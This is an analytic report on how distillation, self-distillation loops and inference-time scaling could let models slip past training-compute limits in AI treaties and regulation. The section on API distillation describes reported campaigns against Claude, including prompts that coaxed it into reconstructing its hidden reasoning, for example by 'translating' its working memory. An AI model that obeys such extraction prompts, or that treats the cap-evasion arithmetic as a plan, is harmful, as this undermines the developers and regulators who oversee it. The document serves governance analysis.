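| What the student learns from | Teacher | Student | 32-billion teacher, 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 2N_T | 6N_S | 64 + 48 = 112 billion FLOP |
| Teacher's probabilities | 2N_T | 6N_S | 64 + 48 = 112 billion FLOP |
| Grades for the student's attempts | 2N_T | 8N_S | 64 + 64 = 128 billion FLOP |

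If the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student, generating the text takes more compute than training the student on it once. The methods use about the same amount of compute per token, so the total depends mainly on how many tokens the student needs.

### What the student gains

DeepSeek showed how much a student can learn from text alone when it released R1 in January 2025. It fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the results for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter students, and the others come from DeepSeek's paper:

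| Model | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 32 billion | 72.6% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% |

DeepSeek also tried RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter base model, which reached only 47%. A small model could therefore learn much more from R1's solutions than from its own trial and error. Later in 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from an updated R1 scored 86%, higher than the original R1, although it also started from a newer base model.

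Thinking Machines Lab measured the compute for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on 400,000 solutions by a 32-billion-parameter teacher brought it to 60% on the same competition. The lab then compared two ways to reach 70%:

| Training | Score | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 400,000 solutions | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Another 1.6 million solutions | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
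| On-policy distillation instead | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation used about a thirtieth of the compute, or a ninth if the solutions already exist and the compute used to generate them isn't counted. (The lab used an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which worked slightly better, but counted the FLOP of the larger one.) Alibaba's Qwen3 report had found a similar advantage over RL. Starting from 55%, RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

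Another of the lab's experiments compared the compute needed to find a skill with the compute needed to copy it. The lab trained a base model with 70 steps of RL, then used the improved model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, and the lab estimates a total compute saving of 50- to 100-fold. The copy also came close to the teacher's score when it practised on a single mathematics problem, with 5,120 graded attempts. The lab argues that RL uses its compute to search for strategies, while the student has to learn only the final one.

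Developers have widely adopted on-policy distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models that use it. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Nvidia trained its flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten teachers, each specialized in a different field. This arrangement would weaken a cap on post-training compute unless the cap counted the teachers' training toward the student's total. Ten specialists could each use the full allowance for RL, and one student could then learn from all of them with little extra compute.

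The compute needed for distillation is still falling. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai) calculates the teacher's probabilities in advance, so the teacher doesn't have to run while the student trains. The paper reports 69.9% on AIME 2024 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after 30 chip-hours. The method works properly only if the same teacher also supplied the student's earlier fine-tuning examples.

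### What limits a student

DeepSeek's student models all learned from the same teacher, but the smallest scored less than half as much as the 14-billion-parameter one. Work by Huang and colleagues suggests one reason. They found that below a critical size, a model can't learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity.

The data also have to cover the situations that the student will meet. A teacher's solutions contain few of the mistakes that a weaker student makes. If the student makes one error per thousand tokens, it will make about ten in a 10,000-token solution, and each one puts it in a situation it rarely saw in training. On-policy distillation reduces this problem because the teacher grades the student's own attempts. But *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a later study, reports that the usual token-by-token grading is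 brittle on long tasks. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out that a common version rewards the teacher's next step whether or not it helps the student finish the task, and even a good step is of little use if the student can't carry out the rest of the plan.

Training on a model's outputs often fails to improve skills that the outputs don't demonstrate. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had learned its style more readily than its knowledge, and they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data covered poorly.

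Fine-tuning can add knowledge directly, but it often weakens other skills. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the company's internal documents, the model's score on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing ordinary chat into the training data reduced this loss, and the lab then used the original model as a teacher to restore the lost skill. The final model scored 41% on the document questions and 83% on following instructions.

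These limits give regulators some protection against broad imitation but not much against narrow imitation, because someone who wants a model to do one dangerous task can train it on demonstrations of exactly that task.

### Distillation through a public API

A developer can train a model on a teacher model's answers without having the teacher's weights. The developer can buy those answers through an application programming interface (API), which companies use to sell automated access to their models.

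Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing this with Claude, in breach of its terms. It first gave figures in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) covers a letter Anthropic sent to US senators in June. Anthropic's September threat report raised the total to nearly 200 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives that report's figure for Moonshot.

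| Company accused | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | nearly 29 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |

Much of the traffic was meant to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of the model's chain of thought, so some prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. Сизов describes another prompt that told Claude to "translate" its working memory into Japanese. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, using it as a reward model for its own RL. On-policy distillation usually needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's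 tokens, but grades written as text can serve a similar purpose. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations in a joint advisory in September. They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Not all of the advisory's details are reliable. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

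*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the claims an attempt to hold back competitors. Alibaba had not commented. The counts come from a rival of the accused companies, and some of the exchanges may not have produced training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period and passed off the answers as its own model's. The evidence makes large-scale distillation through APIs very likely, but it doesn't show how much distillation improved these companies' models.

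### Why the teacher's compute can disappear

Neither side has published the length of these exchanges. If each contained 1,000 generated tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens. A teacher that used 100 billion parameters per token would need about 3 × 10²² FLOP to generate them, and a student that used 30 billion would need about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP to train on them once.

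As in the earlier example with Chinchilla's text, the student's developer would declare only its own 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, because it would treat the text as data, much like a web page. The teacher's owner would count the other 3 × 10²² FLOP as inference for a paying customer, and would attribute the teacher's much larger pretraining and RL compute to the teacher alone. Both reports could be honest. Epoch AI notes that policies typically count only the student's run. The US agencies similarly complain that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it took from other models.

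Records are less complete when the text passes from one party to another. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop than querying the model directly. A developer that buys these conversations doesn't have to contact the teacher model's owner and may not know which model wrote each answer.

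Generating training data for a student does not always take extra compute. During RL, the teacher generates huge numbers of rollouts, which developers usually throw away. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) proposes saving them, along with their rewards and the probabilities the teacher assigned them, then training a student on the best candidates. A rule that counted the compute used to generate synthetic data might add nothing to the total in this case, because the rollouts were already generated as part of the teacher's RL training.

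All this can happen inside one company. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth. It also estimates that using GPT-4o to generate synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. Phi-4 is an extreme case, since few models rely so heavily on synthetic text.

A treaty that banned every large training run would restrict future teacher models as well as students, but it wouldn't remove the teachers that already exist. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6N rule, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat more than the rough estimate from chip-hours and over three times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. R1's weights are already public, so anyone with enough chips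 can use it to teach a smaller model.

### A loop without a stronger teacher

Ordinary distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student in some respect. A model can be its own teacher if it performs better with more time or information. *When to Follow the Teacher* describes on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has information the student lacks.

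Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered what would happen if a developer repeated this many times. The developer first amplifies a model by letting it think at length or make many attempts, then trains a successor to give equally good answers without the extra thinking, and then amplifies the successor. If every round starts from a better model, capability could keep rising without another large pretraining run. Ord wrote that this would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement.

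The template for this argument is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go without human examples. Its neural network, which started with random weights, estimated the best moves and the likely winner from a given position. In each round, two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, using a search program that ran the network thousands of times to look several moves ahead. The search chose better moves than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's moves and the winner of each game, and started the next round with the improved version.

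After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised account, gives 29 million games for the full 40-day run, which implies about 1,160 rounds. With search, the final system was rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a professional player. The loop therefore put a great deal of skill into the network, but most of the system's advantage over humans still depended on search.

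Go suits this process unusually well, because the rules determine who won and a search almost always improves on the network's first guess. Among the uses of language models, mathematics and programming come closest to Go, because a program can check many of the answers. For essays, Ord suggested generating many drafts, editing them and keeping the best, but the process can then improve only as far as whatever judges the drafts can tell good work from bad.

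Filtering is essential when a model is trained on its own answers. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own unfiltered answers, and at every practical learning rate it became worse at following instructions. Such answers give the model no new information, and small random differences between batches gradually shift it away from its original behaviour.

RL against a checker already follows part of this recipe, since it samples many attempts and reinforces the best. Ord's loop also requires the successor to do without the long thinking, so that the next round has something to build on. The evidence on this step is mixed. In Ord's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor, most of the gain disappeared when the answers were equally short. But in a small eight-chip experiment described in LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a model learned to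 reason more briefly from a teacher of the same kind without losing performance. That saves compute on answers the model could already give, which is easier than making a successor more capable.

Ord wrote that the process could fail because it levels off quickly, needs a larger model at every round, or takes years of engineering. The revised account adds that nobody had yet seen a lab use it successfully for language models, which "should give pause".

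### Testing the loop against the data

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026), Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in public data on models' sizes and prices. Good reasoning has to be cheap for a developer to generate vast amounts of it. Ruiloba Portilla multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a standard collection of benchmarks, then tracked the cheapest model that reached each score. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, reasoning that costs $1 million today would cost about $14,000 in a year.

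The figure is uncertain. A weighted average gives a 32,000-fold fall a year, but only a 27-fold fall when excluding one score level, where the very expensive o1 set the starting price. These are API prices, which depend on profit margins and better chips as well as on the amount of computation, so a 73-fold fall in price doesn't mean the same work takes 73 times fewer FLOP.

Models have also become smaller than the size that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws recommend for their training compute. The ratio of actual to recommended size falls to about 0.58 of its previous value each year, halving roughly every 15 months. The models themselves may still be growing, because the recommended size grows with training compute. Models below the recommended size take less compute to run, which helps anyone generating synthetic data. The trend can't continue forever, since Ruiloba Portilla cites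 an estimate by de Vries that the critical size is around 30% of the recommended size. At the current rate, models that started at the recommended size would reach that limit in a little over two years.

Both trends make the loop cheaper, but neither shows that anyone is running it. A company that serves hundreds of millions of users wants small, cheap models anyway, so the data would look much the same if the loop didn't exist. Ruiloba Portilla similarly concludes that the preconditions are in place but the loop itself isn't observable. Stronger evidence would be a series of models built on the same pretraining run, each better than the last at answering without extended thinking, plus records, which only the developers have, showing that each was trained on its predecessor's best outputs.

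How much compute a loop would use depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model makes 16 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, and has a 10% chance of success each time. It will solve about 81% of the problems at least once. Generating the attempts takes 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training on one correct solution to each solved problem takes 3.9 × 10¹⁹. A post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP would allow about 340 such rounds if it counted both steps, or about 27 for a model with 100 billion parameters. If the cap counted only the training step, it would allow more than seven times as many.

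## Spending more compute when the model is used

RL, fine-tuning and distillation all change a model's weights. A user can also get better results from a finished model by spending more computation on each task. The value of a pretraining limit therefore depends partly on how far this extra computation can make up for a smaller training run.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential scaling, where a model works longer on one line of reasoning, from parallel scaling, where it makes several independent attempts.

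A longer chain of thought is the simplest sequential method. The model writes down intermediate results, which it can use in later steps or recognise as mistakes. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer, it uses at least 21 times as much compute as for the answer alone.

With repeated attempts, the user asks the same question k times. The chance that at least one answer is right is pass@k, the measure that researchers also use to study RL. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, this gives:

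| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

When a model writes many answers, a person or program still has to find the right one. With a perfect checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, 100 attempts raise the success rate from 2% to 87%. A user who can't tell which answer is right and picks one at random is right 2% of the time, however many answers the model writes.

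An imperfect checker falls in between. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If about two in every 100 attempts are right, it will accept those two and about one wrong one, so the first answer it accepts is right about two-thirds of the time. Making more attempts doesn't raise that rate.

Voting can replace a checker if the right answer is the most common one. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer reaches 10%, a vote over many attempts will almost always pick the right one. But if 2% of attempts give the right answer and 10% make the same mistake, adding more attempts makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

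The formula also has to use the success rate on the specific problem, which can differ from the benchmark average. If a model scores 2% because it always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the others, repeated attempts won't raise its score.

### Search and teams of agents

Repeated attempts waste work when a model makes a good start and then goes wrong. In a tree search, the model proposes several possible next steps, a scorer estimates which are promising, and the software continues only from those. For a problem with five steps and three options at each, exploring every path means writing 363 steps, while keeping the best two options at each stage means writing 27. How well this works depends on the scorer, because the search can't recover a good path it dropped early.

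A scaffold can also coordinate several copies of a model. One copy divides the job into parts and assigns them to the others, which work separately with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The first copy then combines their results. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the scaffold periodically replaces earlier text with a summary.

Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that a single job of this kind can take hundreds of model calls, and adds that the total inference compute can far exceed the training compute. That can be true of the total across all of a model's users, but a single job uses far less. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, 500 calls of 10,000 tokens each take 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of a 10²⁴ FLOP pretraining run.

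### Ord's argument about thresholds

Before describing the training loop covered in the previous section, Ord made a simpler argument about finished models. If more inference compute improves performance, a user could amplify a model that was trained with less compute than a threshold allows until it performs like one trained with more. Ord offered a rule of thumb in February 2025:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

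A model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference compute would perform roughly like one pretrained with 10²⁷ FLOP (in exponents of 10, 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which is well above the thresholds in the EU AI Act and the revoked US order. A user with a few important tasks could use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference compute on those and nothing extra on the rest.

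The main limitation Ord described is that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more compute doesn't help, and raising the plateau takes research and engineering. As evidence that companies were making progress, Ord cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 was a more capable model, so the test doesn't show what o1-mini could have done with the same compute.

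Ord first wrote that inference scaling could break the whole approach of using thresholds, but by October 2025 had revised this to say that it "complicates" them. Ord would keep thresholds because large models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be the ones with the most training compute. This is a good defence of a threshold that selects models for closer evaluation. It helps less with a treaty that bans large training runs to keep everyone below a dangerous level of ability, because a small model that reaches that level is dangerous even if a larger one would be more capable.

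Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1 as a real case because it matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. R1 shows that a model trained with less compute than the EU threshold can perform as well as a leading one. However, both models reason at length, so comparing them doesn't show how much of R1's performance came from inference compute.

### Early estimates of the exchange rate

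Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) tried to measure how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, they studied several methods and estimated what might be possible relative to models like GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Equivalent saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
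| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts, such as coding and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The first row excludes tasks that depend on specific facts. This makes sense because a model that never learned a fact usually can't work it out by thinking longer.

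The amount of inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute can change with the level of skill. Villalobos and Atkinson tested systems that play the board game Hex, using a tree search to look ahead before each move. For weak players, about 40 times more search replaced 10 times more training. For strong players, about 13 times more search replaced 40 times more training, because training alone couldn't bring them close to perfect play.

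In the coding results, the trade between training and inference compute depended heavily on recognising a right answer. With unlimited tries, a small model could make up for a very large difference in training compute. When the system could submit only ten of its answers, the largest trade was 28 times more inference compute for 10 times less training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the huge trades in the table's last row, because they had extended the trend to twice the range of their data. On an easier mathematics benchmark, performance levelled off even with unlimited tries.

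Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give similar figures. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which performance levels off. For mathematics and coding, they repeat the range in the last row. The two papers share an author and much of their evidence, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Its example of how a regulator might include inference also miscounts an increase from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per request as three orders of magnitude. The increase is four orders of magnitude, which is outside the 100 to 1,000 times covered by their general rule.

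On these estimates, Ord's example of replacing three orders of magnitude of training compute with four of inference compute is too optimistic for most tasks. Villalobos and Atkinson expected training savings that large only where answers are easy to check, and only with five or six orders of magnitude more inference compute. For ordinary language tasks, a model trained at a treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit might instead perform like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

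### Data from reasoning models

The early estimates predate o1 and the other models trained to reason at length. In August 2026 Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on newer data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models. The data covered four benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by number of tokens, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute made it possible to compare models trained with different amounts.

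Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole benchmark, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The first count is 14.4 times the second, a difference of about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla gives it as 1.4.

The difference in compute is probably smaller than the difference in tokens. If both groups followed Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling rule, the models with ten times the training compute would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and use about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The smaller models would need about 4.6 times as much inference compute to make up for a tenfold difference in training compute. That is a better rate than Villalobos and Atkinson expected, but it comes from one score on one benchmark, and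 the training figures for most closed models are estimates.

Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores levelled off in every half-year release period, although the number of tokens at which they peaked generally grew over time. The levelling off is weaker evidence for a limit than it seems, because each curve combines results from different models. If the models that write the most are weaker, the curve will flatten even if each model would improve with more tokens. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, which produced the largest trades between training and inference compute in the earlier work.

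Ruiloba Portilla avoids some of these problems by comparing the scores of two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at low and high reasoning effort. OpenAI released both on the same date and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model scored higher throughout. It also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks.

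Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models make better use of extra tokens on harder tasks. If so, inference compute would be a poor substitute for training compute on many of the tasks that worry regulators most. But each model's trend is based on only two effort settings, and the high setting uses far fewer tokens than recent tests of agents do.

### Long tasks and very large token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run agents for much longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, counting the text they read as well as what they wrote. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and the software summarised earlier work when a session became too long. On five benchmarks, the researchers compared their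 largest budget with the top of the range that evaluators normally use:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
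| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because the usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

Some of the gains depended on software that checked the answers. A problem counted as solved if any submission was right, even if the model couldn't identify which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 when they received feedback on whether each answer was correct. A user asking an expert question would rarely have such software.

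Hacking tasks often have a clear test of success, because an agent can see whether it has broken into a system. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. In a separate study of two simulated cyberattacks, AISI found that progress rose steadily with each proportional increase in tokens, with no sign of a plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

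AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need to do the task. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI also found that agents tend to use millions of tokens on tasks that take a person an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week. On MirrorCode, a benchmark where agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

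Not all of these results show inference replacing training. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a longer job needs more tokens, just as it takes a person more time. A model has to write all the code for a large program even if it never makes a mistake. When AISI raised the budget, some agents may simply have had enough tokens to finish work they could already do. For tasks that are easy to check, Redwood Research expects extra effort to help, but with poor returns. Doubling the length of task a model can manage would take perhaps eight times the compute.

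In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), most models stopped improving after about 50 tool calls on a hacking benchmark, but the inexpensive DeepSeek v4 Flash kept solving more tasks past 800. This comes closer to showing that inference compute can substitute for a stronger model, since Flash could partly make up for weaker individual steps by taking more of them. But on a benchmark for defending computer networks, the runs that spent more did not necessarily score higher.

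Newer models generally make better use of a large inference budget. According to *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the most capable models of April 2025 stopped improving after a few hours of work on a test of replicating research papers. AISI found that extra tokens helped recent models much more than older ones. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from pretraining. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI kept the same base model through the GPT-5 series, at least part of it came from training after pretraining, which a limit on pretraining compute wouldn't restrict.

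Even the newer agents eventually slow down. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, such as making code run faster, where a program could score every submission. They compared the agents with the simple alternative of starting from scratch many times and keeping the best result.

They measured progress with Elo ratings, best known from chess. A lead of 400 points means winning ten times for every loss. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute. To see why, suppose one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten attempts wins ten times for every loss.

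Some agents improved faster than this at first, because they could learn from their earlier attempts. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below it in the combined results. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points more than one long session and 355 more than ten short ones. (Elo records which solution is better but not by how much, so a steady rise can consist of tiny improvements.)

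The evidence doesn't establish a general ceiling on what a trained model can do when given more compute. A score reported as a plateau may only be the score the model had reached when the evaluator's budget ran out, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that a plateau score isn't well defined if performance never levels off. But even if performance keeps rising with compute, it can rise too slowly for a small model to catch up with a larger one.

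### Gains from scaffolds and restricted assets

More compute is only one way to improve a finished model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements that don't come from a better base model "non-model gains", and divide today's into three kinds. Inference gains come from more computation at run time. Systems gains come from scaffolds, tools and better instructions. Asset gains come from giving the model something that its developer and testers didn't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

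As an example of inference gains, they cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that performed on par with OpenAI's o3-mini and other larger reasoning models by using a special method of combining its own answers. Alibaba used distillation for its Qwen3 models, so some of the small model's strength may have come from a larger teacher. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

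Their main example of a systems gain is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. A good scaffold usually takes expertise to develop, but anyone can copy it once the design is public. Better base models can also make complex scaffolds more useful, so a developer's tests before release may miss what the model can do in scaffolds that others build later.

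In practice, gains from scaffolding are hard to separate from gains from extra compute. A team of agents uses more tokens than a single model, so part of its advantage may come from the extra compute. To measure the scaffold's contribution, an evaluator would have to compare the two at the same token budget. Goemans and colleagues also define systems gains broadly enough to include fine-tuning for a narrow use, which changes the weights and would count toward a post-training cap.

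Gains from assets are the hardest to estimate. A government might combine an ordinary model with secret information about software flaws or weapons, and nobody outside the government could test the result. Lowering the pretraining limit or counting inference compute would not reveal the gain. But few organisations hold such assets, while almost anyone can use scaffolds and extra compute.

### Who can afford it

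A user with only a few tasks can greatly increase the compute used on each one. Using 10,000 times the normal compute on one 1,000-token answer from Chinchilla takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 10% of its peak speed could do that in about four hours. Doing the same for a million answers would take 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the compute used to pretrain Chinchilla.

Long agent sessions are also fairly cheap. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a second-hand summary of AISI's hacking tests, reports that a 50-million-token run costs about $10 on average and $60 at most. At the average price, 1,000 runs would cost $10,000, which a small company or a criminal group could afford.

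Large-scale use is harder because, as Ord points out, a model that needs 100 times the usual inference compute can do only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. The first systems to match human workers this way might cost more than the workers, which would slow their effect on the economy. Stolen model weights would also be less useful to a thief who wanted to offer a large service and would still have to pay for the chips. But someone who wants help with a single weapon needs only a few good answers, and amplification increases the number of models that could provide them.

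AI companies are best placed to use compute-heavy inference widely, since they own or rent the most chips. Villalobos and Atkinson expected them to sell a cheap version to the public and keep more costly versions for themselves or a few customers, perhaps to speed up their own research. The capacity for such work is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

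The cost of reaching a given level of performance is also falling. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost roughly a third as much, even though each token was more expensive. The top of Epoch AI's estimated range is a tenfold fall in cost per year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow as models approach the smallest size that can handle general agentic work.

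## How the gains combine in a model that stays under the limit

A developer at a pretraining limit can use RL, distillation and extra inference compute on the same model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement is a good test case because it bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and, separately, post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. A developer can use all three methods and stay below both limits.

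### A worked budget

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 30 billion parameters for each token. The developer then fine-tunes it on 8 billion tokens of a stronger teacher's reasoning and runs RL on 400 billion tokens of rollouts. After release, customers give the model a million tasks a day, at a million tokens each. The rules of 6N for training, 8N for RL and 2N for use give these totals:

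| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | In a pretraining declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) | 9.0 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) | 1.4 × 10²¹ | No |
| RL | 8 × (30 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) | 9.6 × 10²² | No |
| All training | Sum of the above | 9.97 × 10²³ | Only the first 90% |
| Use, per day | 2 × (30 × 10⁹) × (10⁶ × 10⁶) | 6.0 × 10²² | No |

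The two post-training stages total 9.7 × 10²² FLOP, so the developer is just under both limits. Customers' use of the model exceeds its total training compute in about 17 days, or sooner if the tasks involve long texts. Serving those customers would take about 7,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 10% of peak speed. A single task takes only 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or ten minutes on one of those chips at that speed.

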